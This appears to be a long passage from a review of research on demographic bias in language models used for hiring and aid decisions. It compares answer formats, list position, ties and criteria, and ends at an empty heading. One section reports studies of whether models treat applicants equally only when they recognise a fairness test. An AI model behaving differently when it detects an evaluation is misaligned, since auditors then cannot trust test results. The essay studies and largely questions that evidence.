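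Twenty of the models had gone through alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. On average, these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Given two applicants with the same qualifications, they would choose the woman over the man about 53 times in 100, the Black applicant over the White one 52 times, and the disabled applicant over the non-disabled one 48 times. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black applicants, but the results for disability were mixed, with some models favouring disabled applicants.

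The advantage for women was about as large as the effect of one more year of education, and smaller than the effect of three more months of work experience. The advantage for Black applicants was equivalent to about two months of experience. This is much less than the eight years that Bertrand and Mullainathan found for a White name, although the two studies measured different things.

Wang and colleagues take their human benchmark from a review of 169 experiments in several countries, in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more. By comparison, the models reversed the racial gap, enlarged the advantage for women and removed most of the disability penalty. The comparison is rough because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick one. The choice of benchmark also matters, since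 Kline and colleagues found that applicants with Black names received only about 8% fewer contacts.

### Before and after alignment training

Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their versions from before alignment training to find where these preferences came from. The last two columns of the table show each effect divided by the effect of one year of education in the same group of models.

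| Trait | Effect on odds before | Effect on odds after | In years of education, before | In years of education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +3% | +13% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black | +2% | +10% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled | −3% | −8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplified the effects of all three traits, by 396% for women, 413% for Black applicants and 152% for disabled applicants. But before this training the models chose almost at random, and qualifications hardly affected their choices either. Training also increased the weight of every qualification, by between 235% and 352%. Relative to education, the advantages for women and Black applicants barely changed, and the disability penalty shrank. The large percentages therefore seem to result mostly from the models choosing less randomly, rather than from race or gender gaining weight relative to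 qualifications. The larger effects still matter to applicants, because they change the odds of being selected and employers use aligned models.

The training data may explain why disabled applicants fared worse. Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related training examples for Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Examples advocating equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Nobody tested this explanation by retraining the model with more such examples.

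### When work experience is missing

Some of the invented applicants had no work experience, so their résumés left out that section and the descriptions of skills it would have contained. This sharply lowered everyone's chances, but it lowered them more for some groups than for others.

The extra penalty was about 4% for women and 5% for disabled applicants. Among applicants without experience, women still had an advantage over men, but it was 10% instead of 15%. The disadvantage for disabled applicants grew from 7% to 11%. Wang and colleagues also report an extra penalty for Black applicants, but in the full set of aligned models it was only 2% and could be due to chance. In the ten before-and-after comparisons, alignment training significantly increased the penalty for all three groups.

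This resembles *statistical discrimination*, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about that person's group. When the résumés did describe skills, better skills raised the chances of women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more than they raised other applicants' chances. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite among employers, with Black applicants gaining less from a stronger résumé. A single average for each group can therefore be misleading, especially for jobs that attract many people without experience.

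### Studies that found the opposite

Perhaps the best-known earlier result is much worse for Black applicants. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that turn text into vectors. They added names to more than 500 résumés, measured the cosine similarity between each résumé and a job description, and selected the most similar 10%. Their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports that White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Black men never had an advantage over White men.

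The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it doesn't show how many applicants lost a place. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to measure the size of the gaps. When one of the models selected 50 résumés from Black and White men, the lower selection rate was on average 0.76 times the higher one. The ratio ranged from 0.04 to 1.0 and was below 0.8 in 55% of cases. The average somewhat exaggerates the bias because the lower rate is always divided by the higher one, whichever group is favoured, so even random selection would give an average below 1.

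Wilson and Caliskan gave these models a short description of the task, in ten versions, but didn't ask whether an applicant was suitable. The models returned only vectors. A name is part of the résumé's text, so it changes the vector and can move the résumé closer to a job description or further away. They found that the length of the document and how common a name is also affected selection. These results matter to employers whose software ranks résumés by similarity, but they don't contradict the newer studies, in which models answered a question.

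Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They varied the language of job advertisements and had six models score applicants. Women got lower scores when an advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. Communal language partly reversed this penalty. Non-White applicants got lower scores when the language hinted at excluding them. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the company, job title, location and date of each advertisement, so their test could not detect such effects. Differences in answer format may explain some of the other conflicts between studies.

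### Names, stated traits and indirect cues

Wang and colleagues told the models each applicant's race, while Gao and colleagues used names to signal it. A small gap in a name test could mean that a model treats Black and White applicants alike, or that it doesn't associate the names with race.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models make that association by asking them to infer users' race from different cues. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, 9% to 36% from first names, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. First and last names together, as in Gao and colleagues' profiles, may be a stronger signal than first names alone.

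The cue used to signal race also changed which group did better. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on requests for salary, health and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clear gaps in opposite directions. The study didn't cover hiring, but it suggests that drawing conclusions about a screen from names alone is risky.

Stated traits leave no doubt about the applicant's group, but US résumés rarely state race. A block of text listing race, gender and disability may also resemble a discrimination test, which could affect a model's answer. Indirect cues such as dialect are more realistic, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) points out that hobbies and languages remain even in anonymised résumés. But indirect cues change more than the apparent group. Rewriting a request in dialect, for example, also changes its grammar and vocabulary.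 Of the models Tonneau and colleagues tested, the one whose answers changed most with dialect never identified users as Black from it.

Comparing two names also cannot show whether one group gained or the other lost. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé without a name. Some models scored the named résumés lower than the nameless version, and others scored them higher. In one case, a model marked down Black, Hispanic and White names alike.

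Most of this evidence is about race and gender in the United States. *Invisible Filters* (2025) tested names that signalled caste or region on transcripts of Indian job interviews, and found no significant effect in four models. It had only 400 data points, so it could easily have missed gaps as small as those Gao and colleagues found.

### Correction or new unfairness

A model that favours Black applicants might be correcting for discrimination elsewhere or adding a new kind. Gao and colleagues see it as a new kind, arguing that a screen should not systematically favour any group. The argument for seeing it as a correction is that employers still contact fewer Black applicants, so a small advantage at the screen could offset a disadvantage at a later stage.

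An offset like this would be badly targeted. Discrimination is concentrated in certain companies, but a model would give about the same advantage at every company that used it. Black applicants could still be worse off at the companies that discriminate most, while White applicants would lose places at companies that had treated everyone equally.

The advantages that the models give also don't match the disadvantages that people face. Women got the largest advantage, although Kline and colleagues found no average gender gap among large US employers. Disabled applicants faced the largest penalty from employers in the review that Wang and colleagues used, and the models penalised them too. It is therefore hard to see this pattern as a correction for employers' bias, even if it helps one group that employers treat unfairly.

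A different defence is that equal résumés may not indicate equal ability. Someone who had to overcome discrimination to get a degree or a job may be more capable than another person with the same record. If so, favouring the first person could improve the employer's predictions. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about groups are accurate. Experiments with invented applicants cannot settle this, because there is no job performance to measure.

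Letting race or sex affect a hiring decision might still be unlawful even if it makes the screen more accurate. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race or sex has engaged in disparate treatment, whether the reason is prejudice or a belief about the group's productivity. The same reasoning applies to a preference for Black or female applicants, though intent may be hard to prove if a model made the distinction.

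## Experiments that change the answer format: rating, yes or no, comparison and ranking

Of the studies above, Gao and colleagues had models answer yes or no about one applicant at a time, while Wang and colleagues had them choose between two. Other researchers have kept the models and applicants the same and changed the answer format. Several found almost no gap between groups when a model scored applicants separately, but a clear gap when it compared them. A large experiment that allowed ties found no such difference.

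### How a comparison can enlarge a small preference

Suppose a model prefers women by the equivalent of 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, *d* is 0.01, which is far too small to detect in most experiments.

Now suppose the model has to choose between a man and a woman with the same résumé. Because their qualifications are equal, the choice depends only on the model's 0.1-point preference for the woman and any random variation in its judgement. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the preference is worth 0.2 standard deviations, and the model chooses the woman 58% of the time. The man's rate is then 0.73 times hers. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 points, the model chooses her 84% of the time.

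If the model can call a tie, and does so whenever two applicants are within two points of each other, almost every such pair will end in a tie. The same preference could therefore look negligible, serious or absent depending on the format.

Comparisons can also be affected by factors that cannot affect a separate rating, such as the order in which the prompt lists the applicants and who else is on the list. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested the second factor in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire a nurse. Applicant A had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and applicant B had six and three. The researchers then added applicant C, who had two and five.

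C is worse than A on both counts but worse than B on only one. Adding C made both models more likely to choose A over B, although it should make no difference to that choice. This happened in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. Psychologists have found the same effect in human recruiters, and call an applicant like C a decoy. A warning that explained the effect did not reliably reduce it.

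With GPT-3.5, the decoy's effect also depended on whether the decoy and the stronger applicant had the same gender. GPT-4 showed no significant difference between same-gender and different-gender pairs. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a group with many applicants could gain an advantage because its members are more likely to have a similar but weaker rival in the pool. Both models are old, and the invented applicants had only two qualifications each, so the size of the effect in a current screen is unknown.

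### Similar scores, different rankings

In a Texas A&M University poster, *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues gave four models identical résumés with names typical of White women, White men, Black women and Black men. When the models scored each résumé separately, the groups differed by less than one point out of 100 (*d* < 0.02). When the models ranked the résumés, White women came first 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and Black men came last 35% of the time.

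On average, Black applicants ranked 0.28 positions lower than White applicants, and men ranked 0.32 positions lower than women. If the two effects add up, White women had an average rank of about 2.2 and Black men about 2.8, where 2.5 is parity.

The pattern varied between models, and the GPT model favoured Black men over White women. This fits the idea that ranking enlarges whatever small preference a model has, since those preferences could easily differ between models. The poster's text doesn't give the number of rankings or state whether the researchers shuffled the résumés, so the result needs confirming in a fuller study.

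Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, also compared scoring with ranking, using real résumés altered to suggest different groups. In one of their tests, GPT-4o-mini gave all five racial groups almost the same average score, between 4.38 and 4.43 out of 5. When it ranked them, the average rank went from 1.7 for Black applicants to 4.3 for Native American applicants, where 3 would be parity.

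The ranking prompt changed both the answer format and how the model received each applicant's race. It stated that every résumé had a different race label and asked the model to return the races in order from best to worst. The wide gaps could therefore come from the labels rather than the format. The study also contains errors. The average ranks of men and women in a two-person ranking must add up to 3, but the figures for GPT-4o are 1.50 and 1.15. In the test that used men's and women's names, all 20 average scores for GPT-4o-mini are identical to those for GPT-4o.

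Rozado (2026) provides better evidence in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. He had language models write CVs and job descriptions for 70 occupations, then asked 22 models to choose the better of two CVs for each job, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that differences between the CVs could not favour either gender overall.

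The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 chose women significantly more often than men. Stating each applicant's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and alternated which gender got which label, the models chose men and women equally often, which confirms that the names caused the gap.

He then had the same models rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women again did slightly better, but *d* was only 0.09 and no model had a significant gap. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time. The ratings therefore account for only part of the 56.9%. Comparing CVs may have strengthened the preference, or models may have given both CVs the same score on the ten-point scale despite small differences.

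### A reversal in charitable aid

Changing the answer format can also seem to change which group a model favours. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested 14 models on invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, or divided $10,000 among them.

In the ratings, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants scored slightly higher than White ones, by 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 points. In the rankings, Asian applicants came 0.067 positions behind White ones. Hispanic applicants came 0.044 positions behind, which could be due to chance, and there was no clear gap between Black and White applicants. So the evidence for a reversal is clear only for Asian applicants.

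All of these gaps are small. When the models divided money, applicants who blamed an outside event, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those who blamed their own choice. The gaps between racial groups were several times smaller.

Lukk also compared obvious tests, in which the requests differed only in the names, with disguised tests, in which they also described different situations. He rotated the names across situations so that no group had stronger cases overall. The typical model split the money equally in every obvious test of race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between White applicants and other groups rose from $36 in the obvious tests to $121 in the disguised ones.

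One explanation is that models treat everyone equally when a fairness test is obvious enough to recognise, but otherwise show a bias. The dollar figures exaggerate the evidence for this because they average the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation alone produces gaps on that measure, and this variation is much larger when the requests differ. Splitting money equally between identical requests is also reasonable, whether or not anyone is testing for bias.

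### A test of the reversal in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they used 12 invented profiles and gave each one 40 different names that signalled four racial groups and two genders.

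The models judged these profiles in three formats: rating one applicant from 1 to 5, giving a yes or no, or ranking four applicants with ties allowed. Before collecting the data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups, covering every combination of three fields, three formats and four contrasts: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men. About two of 36 tests would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for multiple tests. None of the 36 gaps remained significant after this correction.

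The main test was whether Black applicants for jobs did better in ratings than in rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). That interval includes a reversal as large as the one in charitable aid, so this test alone doesn't rule out a reversal of that size.

In the rating format, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half the advantage Lukk found. The difference was significant only before the correction, and four of the five models favored Black applicants, so there may be a real but tiny advantage. In the yes-or-no format, 56% of applicants passed, and the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no difference.

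Vohra and Ravikiran ran another 3,000 hiring rankings to get a more precise result. The combined estimate was a gap of 0.008 positions, and the data rule out a gap larger than 0.052 positions in either direction. Any penalty for Black applicants in hiring is therefore smaller than the 0.067 positions that Asian applicants lost in the aid study. The researchers added these rankings after seeing their first results, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than if they had planned them. The lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.067 positions.

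They also tested whether their method could detect a known bias by planting gaps in the triage rankings and trying to recover them.

| Planted gap (standard deviations) | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably detects large gaps, but not gaps of 0.05 or 0.10, which are about the size in dispute. The case against a reversal in hiring therefore depends mostly on the extra rankings.

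They also reran the original aid requests on their own five models. The two gaps were in the same directions as before, but both could have been due to chance. The reversal may depend on something about the aid requests, or it may be too small to confirm with this much data.

The study has other limits. Names were the only signal of race and gender, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in four of the five models. When they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Employers may well use models with reasoning on, so the gaps in real hiring screens could be even smaller.

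### A sampling error that looked like bias

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried rephrasing the question, which at first seemed to make a large difference. With the original wording, applicants with Black names averaged 3.20 and those with White names 3.15. With one reworded version, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43. This gap would have been much larger than any other in the study, and in the opposite direction.

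The cause was a mistake in how the researchers assigned names to profiles. In the main experiment, every profile appeared with every name. For the rewording test, they used a smaller sample and assigned names by a repeating pattern. The pattern's length divided evenly into the number of profiles, so each profile kept getting names from the same part of the list, and Black names appeared more often on weaker profiles. With the original wording, profiles with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with White names averaged 3.39.

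This difference accounts for almost the entire gap. When the researchers compared the same profiles under both wordings, the effect of rewording was between −0.02 and −0.01 points. They repeated the test with names spread evenly across profiles and again found no effect. Paired tests keep qualifications equal to prevent this error, but a badly drawn subset can reintroduce it.

### Whether models recognise fairness tests

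If models behave better when they recognise a test, a result of no bias could be misleading. Vohra and Ravikiran examined this by having the models rank four kinds of lists. In separate sessions, they showed the models a sample of these requests and asked what the requests were for. In one version of the question, all five models chose from a list of purposes that included testing for bias. In another, the models answered in their own words.

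| What differed between the four applicants | Lists that ended in a tie | Called a fairness test when picking from a list | Called a fairness test in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from different racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Qualifications, with names from different racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Qualifications, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

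The models nearly always recognised the obvious test of race, and always ranked the applicants equally. They also tied every list in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may give equal ranks to applicants with equal qualifications whether or not they recognise a test.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the request looked like a test in every case where the applicants were equally qualified. The models described even the hobby lists as fairness tests. Lukk had argued that equal treatment was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally when applicants' needs had different causes. But the cause of a need, unlike a hobby, is relevant to the decision.

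In the two disguised rows, the results depended heavily on the format of the follow-up question. When the models picked from a list, they labeled 70% of the disguised race tests as fairness tests. They chose that label slightly more often when all four names came from the same racial group and there was no racial contrast to detect. When they answered in their own words, they almost never mentioned fairness in either case. The list of options probably suggested the answer, and the disguise seems to have worked.

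So recognition is a good reason to distrust a finding of no bias from a test with identical résumés, but it doesn't explain why these models also showed no clear racial gap in the disguised rankings.

### Forbidding and allowing ties

The most direct evidence on ties comes from *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026). Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made versions that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The résumés had no names, and the only signals of background were in a section on community work, activities and interests.

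Nine open-weight models compared each version with a copy that left out this section. Across 41,717 comparisons, the researchers forbade ties in one set, allowed them in another and encouraged them in a third. When ties were possible, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever applicant came first in the prompt.

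The forced choices also favoured longer résumés. A version with a neutral activities section won 65% of its comparisons against a copy without one. Versions that suggested an ethnic background won between 59% and 63% against the same copy. An auditor who saw only that the models preferred, say, the Vietnamese version to that copy could wrongly conclude that they favoured Vietnamese applicants rather than more complete résumés.

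When Chen and Xiao compared résumés with an Anglo résumé and forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The gap disappeared when they allowed ties, and they conclude that the format created the disparity. They don't explain which group or model the 0.39 comes from, and it is much lower than the ratio of the lowest to the highest win rate above, which is about 0.91. The 0.39 is better treated as an example of how misleading a forced choice can be than as a typical result.

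The models' scores support the view that any underlying preference was small. When they rated résumés from 0 to 100, any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points, even though the models could usually identify the background when asked. They were correct in 76% of cases overall and in every case with the strongest signals.

The yes-or-no format was less useful because most of the models shortlisted everyone, so their selection rates could not differ between groups. A yes-or-no question can hide a preference that a forced choice would enlarge. *Can AI Judge You?* likewise found that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation.

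### The effect of list position

The order of applicants often matters more than their names. In Rozado's study of CVs, the models chose the first applicant 63.5% of the time, which is further from 50% than their preference for women. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first position and one favoured the second. In *Can AI Judge You?*, however, all four models picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. An employer therefore can't use the same correction for position with every model.

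The effect of order also depends on whether being chosen is good or bad for the person. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. When being chosen was good, as with a promotion or a loan, the models chose the person named first 57.2% of the time. When it was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, order had much less effect. If the models simply tended to repeat the first name in the prompt, the effect should have been similar in both cases.

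Gender followed a similar pattern. The models picked women for 56.4% of the favourable choices but only 48.7%, close to half, of the unfavourable ones. A general preference for women would have protected them from layoffs about as much as it helped them get promotions. The cause seems to be more specific to choosing a winner, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller position effect than Rozado's CV study did. The first of four applicants gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with about 0.54 standard deviations in Rozado's study. One likely reason is that Rozado's CVs were closely matched, while Vohra and Ravikiran's applicants differed in quality. Position can affect the choice more when applicants are similar. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested newer models.

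They describe the audit's own effects as comparable to or larger than any demographic bias. The largest racial or gender gap in their rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimated effect of position was almost twice that, but the difference could be due to chance.

Position can create a gap between groups in a working screen, even though it has no direct connection to race or gender and researchers can cancel out its effect by showing every pair in both orders. Suppose the software lists applicants in the order they applied, and men come first in 60% of the pairs that include a man and a woman. If the first applicant wins 63.5% of the time and gender has no effect, men win 52.7% of these pairs and women 47.3%, a ratio of 0.90. Listing applicants alphabetically could do the same, because surname initials vary between ethnic groups.

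Rozado recommends repeating each comparison with the applicants in random order and averaging the results. This removes the advantage of position but, like averaging repeated runs, leaves any preference for certain names in place.

### Why the results differ

Differences in how similar the applicants were explain much of the disagreement. The largest gaps appeared when applicants had identical or closely matched résumés and the model had to pick a winner or rank them. With nothing else to separate the applicants, a slight preference for a name could decide the result. When applicants' qualifications differ, those differences decide most comparisons. Wang and colleagues also forced a choice, but between applicants with different qualifications, and their models favoured women only about 53% of the time.

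Rules about ties matter most when applicants are nearly equal. Lukk's ranking prompt gave models no valid way to declare a tie, but some did so anyway, mostly in the obvious tests. He first excluded these answers, and adding them back only reduced the gap for Asian applicants from 0.067 positions to 0.065. In the hiring study, the models could declare ties but never tied the disguised lists. The rule on ties therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies, though a model might rank people differently when the prompt allows ties.

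Other differences are harder to separate. In Lukk's study, models always rated requests one at a time and ranked them together, so the reversal could come from the ranking task or from seeing other requests. The studies also used different models. Rozado tested many from 2024 and early 2025, while Vohra and Ravikiran tested ones from 2026, which may have weaker preferences. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models while changing only one thing at a time: whether ties are allowed, how similar the applicants are, or whether the model sees them together. *Small Changes, Big Impact* does part of this by testing the same models with direct comparisons that allow ties, and with scores and shortlists.

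There is currently strong evidence that the answer format can change the size of a gap, but much weaker evidence that it regularly reverses the gap's direction.

### When the employer's screen also forbids ties

A gap that disappears when ties are allowed can still affect real applicants, because even a small preference can decide who gets a place when a screen forces a choice. Castleman and colleagues note that many working screens rule out ties, and they found that models do not reliably abstain between equal candidates even when they can.

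Forced choices between identical résumés can overstate the gap in a real pool, where most applicants differ in their qualifications. The model from the start of this section, which has a preference for women worth 0.1 points, chose the woman in 58% of such choices, an impact ratio of 0.73 for men. If an employer uses it to rank a large pool whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, and takes the top 10%, the impact ratio for men is 0.98, because the preference changes the result only for the few people very close to the cut-off.

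Rating candidates separately doesn't guarantee a small gap in selection rates either. The *d* of 0.09 in Rozado's ratings is negligible by the usual conventions, but it would give an impact ratio of about 0.85 if the top 10% went forward. The same preference would probably produce a smaller *d* among real applicants, because their qualifications vary more than those in Rozado's closely matched CVs.

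Forced choices matter most when many applicants are nearly equal at the cut-off, which could be common because models often give many applicants the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that 67% of pairs of answers received identical scores. In almost every group of four answers, at least two tied for the top score.

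Suppose 25 men and 25 women have the same score and compete for the last 20 places. If the employer draws lots, 10 men and 10 women go forward on average. If the employer instead has the model rank all 50, with the same preference of 0.1 points and the same random variation as before, about 11 women and 9 men go forward. Allowing ties in the ratings doesn't remove the gap if the employer then breaks them with a forced ranking.

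Drawing lots among people with the same score ignores any real differences between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, direct comparisons revealed real differences that were not visible in the scores, identifying the better answer 66% of the time when the difference was small and 94% when it was large. A forced choice between two applicants may likewise reflect which one is better, as well as the effects of name and position.

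An employer could try to keep the useful part of each comparison by running it in both orders, accepting the result only if the same person wins twice, and drawing lots otherwise. A preference based on names would survive this check, so the employer would also need to remove the names. Removing names was enough to produce equal results for men and women in Rozado's experiment, but his CVs contained no other signs of gender. Real CVs often contain signs of an applicant's background, and the models Chen and Xiao tested could usually infer it from a few sentences about hobbies and community work.

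## Experiments that change the criterion, the wording and the surrounding instructions

An employer can also change the criterion the model judges, the wording of the question, and the rest of the prompt. A consistent model may change its answer when "Does she have the listed skills?" becomes "Would she fit our culture?", because that is a different question. It should give the same answer if only the wording changes, as when "Should we interview her?" becomes "Is she worth interviewing?" If the question is reversed to "Should we reject her?", the model has to swap yes for no to keep the same decision.

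### Choosing what to predict

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the choice of what a system predicts can itself put a group at a disadvantage. A computer cannot measure "a good employee" directly, so someone has to choose a measurable substitute, such as sales or length of stay. If members of one group leave jobs sooner on average, a system that predicts length of stay will select fewer of them, even if they would do the work as well as the people it selects. More accurate predictions would not help, because the disparity comes from the outcome the employer chose.

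An employer using a language model makes this choice by writing a sentence. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a developer job, and 40 of each have all the listed skills. A model that accurately judges who has those skills passes 40 men and 40 women, an impact ratio of 1.0.

Suppose the employer asks which of these 80 people fit the company's culture, and describes a team that goes climbing at weekends. If 20 of the men and 10 of the women mention a sport, and the model passes only those people, the ratio is 0.50. As with the rule about gaps between jobs, a paired-application test would not detect this disparity.

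Finally, suppose the employer asks how likely each of the 80 is to be hired, and employers have hired 25% of men with these skills and 20% of women with them. An accurate model gives every man 0.25 and every woman 0.20, so a cut-off of 0.22 passes all 40 men and no women. Real predictions would also vary with the rest of the résumé, making the result less extreme, but the model would still reproduce employers' discrimination by predicting it accurately.

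There is evidence that human recruiters' use of cultural fit disadvantages some groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi summarise a 2012 study in which the sociologist Lauren Rivera found that interviewers at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities and style of self-presentation. The interviewers called this fit with the organisation, but it favoured people from privileged backgrounds.

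For language models, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* comes close to comparing criteria directly. Five models scored 60 Japanese-style résumés, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. They gave separate scores from 1 to 10 for relevance to the role, experience, fit with Japanese workplace culture, and the applicant overall. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher overall and 0.14 points higher on cultural fit, so the criterion made almost no difference to the gap. The higher scores for women are somewhat surprising, since women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan and a model that imitated employers might have favoured men.

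The design could hide a larger effect, though. Each model gave all four scores in one answer, so one score may have influenced another. The résumés in each pair also differed only in the name, so the kind of gap in the climbing example could not appear.

### Asking for the chance of being hired

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used the criterion that seems most likely to reproduce employers' bias. They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate, from 0 to 10, the probability that a client would hire a freelance developer. They created 10,800 profiles by combining every value of every attribute, such as skills, experience and daily rate, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Because the attributes vary independently, a simple regression shows how much each one changes the score.

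| Difference from a strong profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client asked for | −2.25 |
| No past projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on-site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name instead of a European man's | +0.002 |
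| Arabic man's name instead of a European man's | +0.001 |

The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the average effects of the names were practically zero. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with copywriters, women scored significantly lower than men. Whether a gap appeared therefore depended on the occupation, even with the same model and criterion.

The daily rate shows how a criterion can matter even if the model does not react to names. The model marked freelancers down for asking less than the client had offered, and its explanations described a low rate as a sign of limited experience. An employer who wanted good work at a low price would probably prefer these freelancers. If women ask for lower rates on average, this rule would lower their scores even if the model ignored gender. But the model also penalized women somewhat more than men for a low rate.

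Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different" criteria to different groups, which seems too strong. For example, a man with an Arabic name lost 0.07 points more than a European man for having no reputation on the platform, but 0.07 points less for lacking experience. These differences are about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and they point in opposite directions.

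They also warn that asking for a hiring probability may have influenced the results, for instance because the model's estimate might reflect whether the freelancer would accept the project. They didn't test another criterion, so the experiment cannot show whether a question about skills would have given different results. They all work for Malt, the online marketplace that supplied the profiles and uses this model.

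### Asking for the stronger summary

A criterion can also favor a particular writing style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 real résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had each of nine models write a new version of the résumé's opening summary, based on the rest of the text. Each model then chose the stronger of the human summary and its own, without being told who wrote which. The prompt didn't mention a particular job.

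The researchers measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one. After they controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the difference was 67 to 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o had the highest, 82, meaning it chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

This preference could be partly justified if the models write better summaries. Text features are an imperfect measure of quality, so the researchers also had 18 people compare some of the pairs. The three models in this comparison tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the person's version. The evidence that models prefer their own writing to that of other models is much weaker. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and in the comparisons with human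 judges, no model showed a significant preference for its own summaries. So "self-preference" may largely be a preference for the style that language models share.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists. They took five applicants at a time and entered each one twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with a summary written by the model. The model then chose four of the ten entries. Entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

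This affects gaps between groups if some groups use AI writing tools less than others, or use different ones. Xu and colleagues raise that possibility but did not test it. Their criterion probably also made style unusually important. Both summaries described the same person, so they differed in little else, and the model had to choose one. A question about whether the applicant has a specific skill would give style less influence.

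They tried two remedies. Instructing the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's figure from 82 to 61 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Taking a majority vote among the model and two much smaller ones reduced the figures to 30 and 23, respectively.

The vote looks better, but that may be partly because it adds noise. If the two small models chose at random, the majority would still match the large model's choice 75% of the time, and that alone would cut 82 to 41. Random votes would also halve the influence of real differences in quality.

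### Paraphrases and reversed questions

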